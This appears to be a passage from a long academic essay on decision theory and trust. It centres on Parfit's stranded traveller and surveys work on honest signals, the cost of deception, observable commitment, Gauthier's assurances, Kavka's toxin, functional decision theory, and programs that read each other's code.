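All of this assumes that other people can tell whether someone has a conscience. Frank expected evolution to favour physical traits that reliably reveal a person's disposition. One piece of evidence he could cite is Paul Ekman's work on facial expressions that betray liars because people can't consciously control them. Ekman is the lie-detection expert whom Yudkowsky cast as the driver.

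A breaker who blushed like a keeper would do better than either a keeper or an ordinary breaker. With the test above, a keeper expects 48, and a breaker who passes as often expects 80. If such mimics can arise, they will spread until f is as high as h. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace this objection to the economist Larry Samuelson. They also quote a later version by Arthur Robson and Samuelson, who note that a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes is a product of evolution, as is its link to the emotion behind it. Mimicry is common among animals, so a theory of honest signals has to explain why it fails here.

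In *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection*, Wärneryd (1997) concludes that explanations based on evolved physical signals of behaviour must fail. He also argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent, and proposes a model of partial transparency instead.

*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, a later paper by Wärneryd (2014), shows that two players can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma even if each can tell only which of two classes the other's strategy belongs to. Class 1 contains the strategies that cooperate with members of class 1, and class 2 contains those that defect against them. If both players cooperate with class 1 and defect against class 2, neither can gain by switching strategies, because anyone who plans to defect against a member of class 1 belongs to class 2 and meets defection. Each player needs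 to know only what the other plans to do to a cooperator, not whether the other is an exact copy of himself.

This makes partial transparency coherent, but it does not rule out mimics. Wärneryd stipulates that a strategy's class is visible, and a class 2 strategy cannot be mistaken for a class 1 strategy. Frank needed a reason why people's faces should also reveal which kind of person they are.

### What it costs to deceive

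One possible reason is that deceiving people takes resources. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each person has a set of preferences and a level of mental sophistication, and higher levels require more resources. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other completely. If he succeeds, he sees what the other wants and can make her believe whatever he likes about what he will do. If he fails, or if the two are equally sophisticated, they see each other's preferences.

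For each level above the lowest, Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of that level by the chance that someone at it deceives a person at the lowest level. They call the smallest of these ratios the "effective cost of deception." They prove, under mild assumptions, that an outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if a player's gain from deviating is smaller than this number.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a player gains 1/3 by cheating a cooperator. Suppose the skill to deceive reduces a player's payoff by 0.1. If deception works one time in five, the expected gain is about 0.07, which is less than 0.1, so cooperation survives. If it works half the time, the expected gain rises to about 0.17 and deceivers can invade.

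Wärneryd's "must fail" is right if anyone can copy the signal without effort or expense, but too strong if copying it takes enough of either. A signal that is reliable enough for small favours may not be reliable enough for a loan, because breaking the promise is more tempting.

Heller and Mohlin also find that, in almost all games, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable, even where deception takes little effort and always works on the less sophisticated. Their proof uses Robson's "secret handshake", in which a few newcomers who recognize each other cooperate among themselves but behave like everybody else towards outsiders, and so do better than the rest. This would give keepers a way into a population of breakers. But the handshake relies on equally sophisticated people seeing each other's preferences, an assumption that Heller and Mohlin call "seemingly mild" and relax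 in an extension. If breakers can learn the handshake, they can again pass as keepers and exploit the newcomers.

### Clear readings and vague ones

Studies that take the quality of observation as given agree that it determines which preferences survive. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) match people at random to play a game and let them see each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are never visible, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game's material payoffs, which in a prisoner's dilemma can only be mutual defection.

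*Evolution of Preferences* shows that an equilibrium that is stable among people who can't read each other may become unstable if they get a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences, even very rarely. Pardo (2017), in a note on the paper, highlights this surprising result and shows that an almost uninformative signal has no such effect, however often people receive it.

A listener is much better off with occasional certainty about someone's character than with constant weak evidence, provided he knows which he has. Critch's predictor, for example, reads people perfectly 10% of the time and guesses otherwise. If a listener using it can't tell the perfect readings from the guesses, 55% of keepers and 45% of breakers will pass his test. In a population with one keeper in five, Bayes' rule shows that a pass raises the chance that a promisor is a keeper only from 20% to 23%, so a listener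 with equal stakes would refuse everyone. If he can tell which readings are perfect, he can trust the keepers they identify and refuse everyone else, however rare keepers are.

### Bagwell's leader

Other work suggests that listeners who are certain of a promisor will stop paying attention. Economists had long argued that a player gains by moving first and visibly committing himself, because the other player then has to adapt. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that this advantage disappears if the other player's view of the first move is even slightly noisy.

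*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game to show why. Its payoffs resemble those of two firms in one market. The leader chooses high or normal output, and the follower then yields or competes.

| Leader's choice | Follower yields (leader, follower) | Follower competes (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| High output | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Normal output | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

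The leader earns more from normal output whatever the follower does. But the follower will yield if it sees high output and compete if it sees normal output. If the follower sees the leader's output perfectly, the leader commits to high output and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Now suppose the follower's report is wrong 1% of the time, and she is sure that the leader has chosen high output. If the report shows normal output, she concludes that it is an error and yields anyway. The leader can foresee this, so he switches to normal output and gets 6.40, which makes her belief wrong. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for the leader to choose normal output and the follower to compete whatever the report shows, so his payoff returns to 3.20.

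The follower begins with r at either 1 or 0, and under Bayes' rule no imperfect test can change it. A driver who is sure that this traveller is a keeper will blame a shifty look on tiredness, and the traveller could then cheat him.

The argument requires a test that people who keep their promises sometimes fail. If only promise-breakers failed it, a failure would prove that the speaker was one, and the listener would have reason to act on it no matter how confident she had been in the speaker.

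### The reply with mixed strategies

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens object that Bagwell's conclusion depends on forbidding the players to randomize. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), they show that his game always has another equilibrium, with mixed strategies, that is close to the perfect-observation equilibrium when noise is small.

In Huck and Müller's game with 10% noise, the leader in this equilibrium chooses high output 90% of the time. The follower yields whenever the report is "high", and 37.5% of the time when it is "normal". A report of normal output is now equally likely to be true or false, so she has no reason to dismiss it. The leader's expected payoff is 4.60, close to the 4.80 he would get with perfect observation.

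The leader's occasional lapse keeps the follower attentive, much as promise-breakers do in Frank's population. But the game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output only 10% of the time, so the players need some reason to expect the equilibrium that favours the leader. In van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection, players select that one.

Huck and Müller ran the game with economics students in Berlin. Each leader wrote his choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips to decide whether the follower got a true report. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose high output in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In another session with 10% noise and ten rounds, it rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9.

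So experienced leaders did not lose their advantage. When the report was "high", followers competed in only 16 of 212 cases. The results are consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The best evidence that followers were randomizing, as the theory requires, would be their response to a report of normal output, but few experienced followers received one. Huck and Müller's own, simpler explanation is that followers mostly treated the report as if it were the leader's actual choice, and that leaders learned this.

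Having to pay to observe the leader can remove the value of commitment, just as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment*, a study of the same class of games, finds that if the follower must pay even a small amount to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as when she can't observe him at all. She has no reason to pay to confirm what she is already sure of. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it can also regain its value among rational players in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy. The equilibrium in those contests also involves mixed strategies.

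### When a procedure is like a first move

Bagwell's problem applies if the promisor picks a decision procedure for the occasion and the listener can work out which one he would pick. Her expectation is then settled before she looks at him. The problem does not apply in the same way if upbringing or habit fixed his procedure long ago and she knows only that some people are keepers and others are not. In that case r is between 0 and 1, so a blush can change what she expects him to do.

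The two cases also differ in timing, because Bagwell's leader has already acted when the follower responds, while the traveller has only promised to act. The traveller's decision procedure can count as a first move only if he will still follow it at the cash machine.

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which each player sees a few of the partner's past actions. They find that when a small share of players are committed to particular strategies, the arrangements that sustained cooperation in earlier models no longer work, though another combination of strategies can still sustain it.

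Franssen objects to Gauthier that only a lone newcomer among rule-followers can take r as given. This objection depends on the same difference between habit and choice. Franssen concludes that when two rational agents confront each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. The evolutionary models can start from a given share of keepers because nobody in them chooses a disposition. They explain how trustworthy people might become common, but they give an agent that is free to revise its procedure no reason to remain trustworthy.

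## Whether it is rational to keep the promise afterwards

The traveller is now in town, standing at the cash machine. Someone brought up to keep his word may pay without thinking about it, but suppose this man stops to think. He already has his lift, the driver can't make him pay, and they will never meet again. Some philosophers hold that a rational and entirely selfish person would still pay. Their argument goes roughly like this:

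1. Listeners trust agents whose decision procedure keeps promises, so these agents fare better than agents whose procedure breaks them.
2. What an agent does now shows which procedure it has, so a traveller who walks away from the machine is not a keeper.
3. An act is rational if it comes from the procedure that serves the agent best.
4. So it is rational for the traveller to pay.

Agents who keep their promises fare better in the desert case, but not in every case. A borrower whose lender is a mediocre judge of character does better by defaulting. The claim that an agent's acts reveal its decision procedure holds for ideal agents, but only roughly for people. Most of the dispute is about whether a good procedure makes the acts that come from it rational.

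### What the traveller does under each theory

Under causal decision theory, the traveller refuses to pay after the lift, because paying would cost him $1,000 and refusing can't put him back in the desert. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, a dialogue that defends a policy-based theory, points out that he would foresee this at the roadside, and his face would reveal it to the driver. Causal decision theory would have him force himself to pay if he had some way to do so, because that would cause the driver to stop, but he can't get the lift by simply relying on himself to choose to pay later.

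Under evidential decision theory, too, the traveller refuses to pay once he reaches the machine, so a driver who can predict this leaves him in the desert. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an evidential agent leaves the $1,000 behind because taking one box is good news about contents the agent can't see. Similarly, while the traveller is still in the desert, learning that he will pay would be good news, since it would mean that the driver will probably take him. At the machine, however, he already knows that the driver took him, and nothing he does now can be further evidence about it. Given the rescue, he ends with G − k if he pays and G if he refuses.

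Under a policy-based theory, the traveller compares the procedures of paying and refusing on arrival, including the effect of each on the driver, rather than starting from the fact that he is safe. If the driver is right 99% of the time, the procedure of paying is worth $989,010 and that of refusing is worth $10,000, so the traveller pays.

Arbital explains this by saying that the traveller answers the question "What will I do once I'm inside the city?" twice. In the desert, the driver reads the answer from the traveller's face, and in the city the traveller acts on it. The two answers agree for the same reason that two calculators, one on Earth and one on Mars, both give 4 for 2 + 2 without exchanging a signal. So when the traveller settles the answer, he should consider both getting the lift and paying the fare. The dialogue distinguishes this from the Golden Rule, because the traveller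 is not treating the driver as he would like the driver to treat him, and both may be thoroughly selfish.

### What walking away would show

People are less consistent than calculators, and a traveller who honestly meant to pay for his lift may change his mind in town. Walking away without paying is evidence about how he decides, but it doesn't prove that he was a promise-breaker all along, and he has still had the lift. A causal decision theorist can even accept that walking away shows him to be a promise-breaker and still hold that he loses nothing by showing it, since nobody is watching.

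*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that a driver who never makes mistakes would never pick up a breaker. "A breaker arrives in town and doesn't pay" is then a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the breaker is rich and that he is dead. We therefore can't show that paying is better by comparing it with what would happen if he refused.

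The problem disappears if the driver makes even rare mistakes. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes a case in which someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000. The driver takes everybody if the number is 1 and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the number was 120, it makes sense to ask what someone who would break the promise would have done in town if the number had been 1.

With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, suppose that 10,000 keepers and 10,000 breakers meet this driver. All the keepers reach town, and each ends with $999,000. On average, one breaker reaches town and ends with $1,000,000 while the other 9,999 die, so the average breaker gets $100. Both sides of the dispute can appeal to these figures. Keepers do thousands of times better overall, but among the people who reach the machine, the one who refuses to pay ends with $1,000 more than each of the others.

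Assuming a small error is not a complete answer, because an agent might want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one. The post's own solution is to ask how the agent would respond to an input, rather than what it would do in a situation. The driver can work out how the traveller's procedure would respond to the observations "I was in the desert" and "now I am in town". A procedure can have a response to observations it will never receive, just as a calculator has an answer to a sum nobody will ever enter. "He would not pay" then describes that response without contradiction.

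### A promise one can sincerely give

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argued from the advantages of having a certain disposition. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) starts instead from what it takes to give one's word. He returns to Hume's two farmers and supposes that the one who wants help first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. This farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so he needs to sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help in return.

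To sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help, the farmer must intend to help and believe that he will. He also believes that he is rational, so he expects to do whatever he has sufficient reason to do. He therefore can't give the assurance unless he thinks he will have sufficient reason to help when the time comes. If only the future effects of an act can give him a reason for it, he will have none, because his own harvest will already be in. He knows this now, so he can't give the assurance, and he harvests alone.

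Gauthier concludes that the farmer has reason to help because assuring his neighbour and then helping is the best course of action he can choose as a whole. He would do even better if he gave a sincere assurance and then didn't help. This might happen, but he can't choose it, because nobody can sincerely intend to help while planning not to.

The argument leaves open another conclusion, that rational people can't make such bargains. Gauthier imagines an objector who tries to avoid both conclusions. The objector first suggests that when the farmer gives his word, his reason to help might outweigh his reason not to, but no longer do so by harvest time. But the farmer would foresee this change, so his assurance still wouldn't be sincere. The objector then suggests that it is rational for the farmer to make himself believe, falsely, that he will have sufficient reason to help. Gauthier thinks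 this trick is unnecessary. If deliberation is meant to make one's life go well, we should judge ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the bargains they make possible.

Gauthier thinks that an agent should honour an assurance if, when the time comes, doing so will leave him better off than if he had given none, and may break it otherwise. Suppose he offered $100 for something worth more than that to him, and then realizes that the seller would have taken $50. He should still pay, because he is better off than if he had made no offer, and nobody would sell to a man who withdraws from every bargain he could have improved. But if he promised to meet someone for a trivial reason and forgot that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview, he may break the promise. The traveller's promise easily meets Gauthier's condition, since keeping it leaves him alive and only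 $1,000 poorer.

The test can prevent mutually beneficial exchanges when luck is involved. In one of Gauthier's examples, the farmer gets 5 if he works alone. Exchanging help gives him 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, which is 6.4 on average. So he would like to give an assurance, but if his luck is bad, honouring it would leave him worse off than if he had never given it. His neighbour can foresee that he would then break it. She expects 8 from helping him and can get 9 by refusing, so she refuses, although both would have gained from an assurance that he was sure to honour.

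Gauthier's remedy is to judge a promise that turned out badly as part of a policy. A farmer who regularly gives such assurances can ask whether the whole policy, including today's loss, leaves him better off than having none. This also changes Gauthier's view of threats. Carrying out a single failed threat leaves the threatener worse off than if she had never made it, but a policy of threatening may justify it. No policy can justify a threat if carrying it out would be a disaster for her that outweighed everything the policy had gained. Gauthier says he missed this limit in his earlier defence of deterrence. He also concedes that no account of reasons will make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time.

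### Kavka's toxin

Gauthier retells a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka about whether anyone can intend to do what he will have no reason to do. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at telling what people intend, and whether you actually drink the toxin does not affect the payment.

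The driver in the desert wants the fare, but the scholar gains nothing if you drink and pays only for the intention. That gives you excellent reason to intend to drink. But you also know that by eight the money will either be in your account or not, and that drinking will only make you ill. If you expect to think of this in the morning and put the glass down, it is hard to see how you can intend tonight to drink. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational.

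Gauthier would drink the toxin. He imagines that you could have yourself strapped to a couch before midnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof of intention, most people would put up with the uncomfortable night for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that deciding to drink is a better way to get the money, because it spares you the night on the couch.

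That argument shows why it would be useful to be able to decide to drink the toxin, which Kavka and those who agree with him never denied. Straps that force you to drink work whether or not you have a reason to, but a decision to drink has to last until morning, and you are free to reconsider it. If drinking is irrational, someone who knows this may be unable to make the decision at all.

### Predicting that one will stick to a plan

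A traveller who has paid every debt for thirty years has good evidence that he will pay this one, but predicting his own behaviour may not get him round this difficulty, because he can predict that he will pay without having decided to. In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes the question of whether you will do something, which you answer from evidence, from the question of whether to do it, which you answer from reasons for acting. If neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you decide to take a walk at lunchtime, you may be certain that you will walk before you have decided to.

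Hieronymi doesn't discuss the toxin, but her distinction applies to it. Evidence that you are the sort of person who drinks is neither a reason to drink nor an intention to drink. But she argues that being certain of a decision doesn't prevent you from making it. You might trust a friend who says you will adopt the child, and still have to deliberate before you decide. So a man who knows he is stubbornly honest can believe, and truthfully tell the driver, that he will pay, even if he is unsure whether he will have sufficient reason to. Gauthier's argument excludes him only because it concerns people who expect to act rationally.

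Edward McClennen defended what he called "resolute choice", the view that it can be rational to follow a plan even at a step where another act looks better. Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes two main kinds of argument for this view. One is that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. The other is that a way of deliberating may be beneficial even though it sometimes leads to acts one doesn't prefer at the time. She suggests that if rational people can be resolute, devices like Gauthier's straps may be needlessly roundabout, since only irresolute people would need them.

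Not reconsidering makes sense when thinking again would take a lot of effort, or when temptation would distort one's judgement. Neither condition holds at the cash machine, where the traveller can see in a second, and correctly, that paying will leave him $1,000 poorer. So the case for resoluteness here depends on the value of the procedure, and whether that value makes it rational to pay is the point in dispute.

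Hieronymi's account of weakness of will may help the resolute side less than it seems to. One of her examples is Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review and knows that he won't. She sees a defect in people who have to plan around their own future decisions as though someone else would make them. A traveller who tries to bind himself at the roadside because he expects to refuse to pay later seems to have the same defect. But Procrastinate thinks his future decision will be a bad one, whereas a causal decision theorist in the desert thinks that refusing will be right once he is in town, and regrets only that the driver can foresee it.

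### Parfit's coconut

Parfit agreed that it would be rational for the stranded traveller to become trustworthy, but denied that this makes it rational for him to pay. Parfit tested the general principle with threats instead of promises in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, a paper he completed in 1994 in response to Gauthier's earlier writings.

Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, the second man should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die as a result.

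Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later held that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. A man about to die over a coconut normally wouldn't have such a reason. Parfit therefore supposes that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, so the disposition has done him more good than harm even if it kills him now. He also supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. It would surely be irrational for the man to die for a coconut minutes before being freed.

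Parfit thinks Gauthier would have to say instead that a disposition must be good for the agent when he acts on it. But trustworthiness is good for the traveller while he is bargaining with the driver and bad for him once he is at the cash machine, so on this version of the principle he may break his promise.

Gauthier's test in *Assure and Threaten* seems open to the same objection when he applies it to policies. The islander would have died years ago without his policy of ignoring threats, so he is still better off for having had it, even if he dies now. By the same reasoning, the traveller should pay, because he has gained more than he now has to pay. Yet it seems sensible to pay for a rescue but not to die for a coconut.

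The traveller got his lift because the driver foresaw this particular payment, whereas the islander's earlier benefit had nothing to do with this coconut. Gauthier could require that the benefit come from the expectation of the particular act, but he would then lose his remedy for unlucky promises, which relies on gains from other occasions.

In Parfit's other main example, adapted from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and realizes that threats are now useless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. His madness benefits him, but it is hard to believe that these acts are rational.

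This is a decisive objection to the claim that any act is rational if it comes from an advantageous state of mind. Gauthier's 1994 account is narrower, because it requires only that an agent's acts fit the intentions he needed earlier. The man could have taken the drug without intending to burn anything, so the burning isn't rational on that account.

Parfit also reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier began with the standard theory that a rational act is the one expected to be best for the agent, and argued that people who hold this theory would benefit by replacing it with his. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if it is false, its implications for what people should believe don't matter. More generally, a useful belief need not be true. Parfit illustrates this with an imaginary demon who rewards people for believing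 that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier replies that beliefs and acts differ. We can judge a belief by whether it is true, however we formed it, but he sees no reason to suppose that individual acts have a similar standard apart from good deliberation. Parfit thinks they do, since we can ask whether each act is expected to be best for the agent. He regards the traveller's payment as an unwelcome side effect of a disposition that was worth having.

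### Schwarz on functional decision theory

A similar dispute concerns functional decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he asked Yudkowsky and Soares for major revisions when he refereed their paper on the theory for a philosophy journal. In one of his examples, a blackmailer can ruin you by revealing a secret and wants one dollar to keep quiet. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly, and you are certain you will never face this situation again. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because blackmailers mostly leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane because the threat has already been made and, in his words, "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

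Schwarz also questions whether followers of functional decision theory fare better. If we compare people who face the same choice, those who pay the blackmailer, or take both boxes when they can see the million, do better. If we also count how people's procedures affect the choices they come to face, followers of functional decision theory often do better. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across many decision problems, however they came to face them. For the 20,000 travellers, the answer depends entirely on which comparison we make.

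In the comments on Schwarz's essay, one defender of functional decision theory argued that the cases in which it does worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect. Schwarz replied that his predictors were fallible, which makes such cases rare but possible. He had also imagined someone who punishes agents for using functional decision theory, and the same commenter objected that no theory can protect its followers from being punished for following it.

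In a stranger case, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the man follows the theory too, he has the child, because his father would probably not have had him if the theory recommended against having children. But he already exists, so having the child only makes him miserable.

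The traveller doesn't need to control anyone else's decision, because both of the relevant calculations are his own. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose only that he himself is the kind of agent who chooses in a certain way. This would be enough to make the traveller pay, without supposing anything about a father's decision. It would also avoid having to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from the one it has. Functional decision theory requires this impossible supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate its consequences. So the problem with perfect predictors arises in another form even when the predictor makes mistakes.

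Schwarz would rather change what agents care about. A proud man who would prefer ruin to giving in to a blackmailer refuses to pay under causal decision theory, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. Similarly, a traveller who would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000 has ordinary causal reasons to pay. This is essentially Frank's solution. It changes the traveller's payoffs, so it doesn't tell us what he should do if he cares only about his money and his life.

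### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called "Bomb" to make policy-based theories look as implausible as possible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) gives a simplified version. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. Taking the right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box either is empty or contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there if he predicted that you would take the right box on seeing it. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The boxes are transparent, and you can see the bomb.

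Under functional decision theory, you take the left box and burn to death. Before the predictor acted, the procedure of taking the left box was almost certain to save you a few hours of cleaning, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing you. Unless you think burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times worse than the cleaning, this was the better procedure, and under the theory you must still follow it. Defenders reply that people with this procedure almost never see a bomb, but that doesn't help someone who does.

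The traveller's case has the same structure, but he has to give up only $1,000 for a procedure that saved his life. Gauthier's 1994 test offers a way to accept paying the $1,000 while rejecting burning to death. Burning to death leaves you worse off than if you had never committed yourself to anything, so by that test you should take the right-hand box. The table applies the theories and Gauthier's test to the main examples, assuming that an evidential agent checks its bank balance before drinking the toxin.

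| | Traveller in town | Toxin at eight | Blackmailer wants $1 | Bomb in the left box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Refuses to pay | Doesn't drink | Pays | Takes the right box |
| Evidential | Refuses to pay | Doesn't drink | Pays | Takes the right box |
| Policy-based | Pays | Drinks | Refuses to pay | Takes the left box |
| Gauthier's test for a single commitment | Pays | Drinks | Pays | Takes the right box |

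An agent who follows Gauthier's test can't protect himself from a blackmailer with a single resolution to refuse, because the blackmailer can foresee that he will give in. But the test works well for promises, because a promisor normally has G already by the time he has to keep his word. Unless something has gone wrong in the meantime, he ends up better off than if he had never made the promise.

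### Who is deciding

In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, Critch gives a reason to pay that doesn't depend on Gauthier's view of rationality. He argues that someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box can't be sure he is really standing in front of it. A good predictor may have worked out what he would do by running a model of him in that situation, and he might be the model. If so, leaving the $1,000 behind causes the predictor to put the million in the real person's box. Similarly, the traveller at the cash machine might exist only in the driver's imagination, while the real traveller is still waiting in the desert.

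One might object that a person can tell he is conscious, and that a figure in somebody's imagination is not. Critch replies that this can't affect the decision if the predictions are accurate. Suppose your procedure is to take both boxes if you are conscious and one box otherwise. An accurate predictor must work out what you do when you take yourself to be conscious, so the modelled version of you also takes itself to be conscious.

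The argument can work even for a causal decision theorist, but how well it works depends on the odds. Let s be the probability the traveller gives to being the imagined one, and suppose he expects the other version of himself to pay. If he is imaginary, paying gets the real traveller a lift and a net gain of G − k. If he is real, paying costs him k. So he should pay when s(G − k) is larger than (1 − s)k, which simplifies to

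s > k/G.

In the desert, s only has to be above 0.1%. Critch suggests that s is 50% for a predictor as good as Newcomb's, which is also enough when G is 100 and k is 40. For the loan of 100 that is worth 110 to the borrower, s would have to be above 91%, so a borrower who expects his other self to repay has no reason of this kind to repay it.

The traveller must also care what happens to the real traveller, as Critch thinks he should, and the driver must predict him by imitating his reasoning. If the driver only notices a blush, the driver imagines no traveller at a cash machine, so s is zero. When a commenter used a similar argument about blackmail, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

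### Commitment instead of rationality

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, which retells the bomb case, proposes that we stop arguing about which act is rational. It lets causal or evidential decision theory remain the account of rational choice, and adds a separate "commitment theory" to study which commitments would have been good to make in advance. Everyone agrees, for example, that a person who expects a skilled predictor to blackmail him would gain by binding himself not to pay. The essay suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand.

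A traveller who has made this "great commitment" stands at the cash machine and thinks that paying is irrational. He finds that he can't walk away, and is glad that he made the commitment before he went into the desert. He pays, as he would have under functional decision theory, but he doesn't have to believe that paying changes the past or maximizes anything. In effect, he agrees with Parfit that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

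The essay's author presents this mainly as a way to make the recommendations easier to accept, and thinks functional decision theory and its relatives are closer to the truth. One commenter objected that the essay gives up too soon on finding an account of rationality under which people could simply always do what is rational. The author replied that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with choice and the other with commitment.

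It is also unclear what the commitment covers. Before he knows his luck, Gauthier's farmer would bind himself to help whether it turns out good or bad, but he would not if he already knew it would be bad. So "what it would have been good to commit to" depends on how much the person knew when he is supposed to have made the commitment. The essay leaves this question to future research, and mentions attempts to keep agents from being stuck with commitments they made in ignorance.

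Gauthier asks whether a person can sincerely promise to do something he thinks will be irrational. The author believes that people can, and gives the example of someone who resolves at night to get up early and does so despite not feeling like it. The author says it is an empirical question whether such a resolution could hold in front of a bomb. A driver has the same doubt about whether a traveller will pay him. He cares only that the traveller pays, not whether the traveller thinks paying is rational. But a traveller who thinks it irrational has a reason to look for a way out when he reaches the cash machine, and the driver has to judge in the desert whether he will find one.

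## Agents that can read each other's procedures

If the driver could read the traveller's decision procedure as a programmer reads code, he could work out whether it ends in payment instead of guessing whether the traveller will look for a way out at the cash machine. This is simple because the traveller's procedure doesn't depend on the driver's. The two traders who leave goods for each other on the same night have a harder problem. Each wants to leave his goods only if the other will, so neither can decide until the other has.

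The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one trader resolves to do whatever his partner does, and his partner resolves to do the opposite. If the imitator leaves his goods, his partner must leave nothing. But then the imitator must leave nothing too, which requires his partner to leave goods. No pair of acts fits both resolutions. If both traders are imitators, they can both leave their goods or both leave nothing, and their resolutions don't determine which. Such cases lend some support to Wärneryd's claim that complete transparency is logically inconsistent, but they show only that some pairs of readable procedures have no definite result.

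### Howard's hierarchy

The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided these circles by arranging conditional strategies in levels. The traders, Ada and Ben, each get 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating therefore lowers a trader's own payoff by 1, whatever the other does, and raises the other's by 2.

At the bottom level, Ada and Ben each cooperate or defect. One level up, Ben can make his act depend on Ada's, so he has the same four plans as Hume's neighbour: always cooperate, always defect, imitate her or do the opposite. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. At the next level, Ada can make her act depend on which of the four plans Ben has chosen. This gives her 16 plans, one of which is to cooperate if Ben imitates her and defect otherwise.

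| Ben's plan | Ada's act | Ben's act | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate Ada | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Defects | Cooperates | 0 |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| Do the opposite | Defects | Cooperates | 0 |

Ben does best by imitating. When he does, Ada gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she has no reason to change her plan either. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and Howard found a similar equilibrium at every higher level.

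The levels prevent contradictions because each plan refers only to plans below it. But Ada and Ben still have to agree on a level and on which of them will be the imitator. A further question in the encyclopedia is why either should expect the other to carry out a plan if ignoring it would bring a higher payoff. Once Ben knows that Ada will cooperate, he gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting, so he faces the same temptation as the traveller at the cash machine.

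### Danielson's programs

The encyclopedia suggests that conditional strategies make more sense as designs for agents than as intentions that players form during a game. The philosopher Peter Danielson took this approach, using computer programs that can read and run one another as his agents. He didn't confine them to Howard's levels, so some pairs run forever without reaching a decision. A good program has to reach decisions and get good payoffs with many different partners, including copies of itself.

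One of Danielson's programs approximates Gauthier's constrained maximizer, which cooperates if the other program would cooperate in return. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, also requires that the other program would respond to defection by defecting. Taken literally, neither rule determines what a program does when it meets its own copy, but Danielson built approximations that cooperate with their copies.

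| Program's payoff against | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Either of these two programs | 2 | 2 |
| A program that always defects | 1 | 1 |
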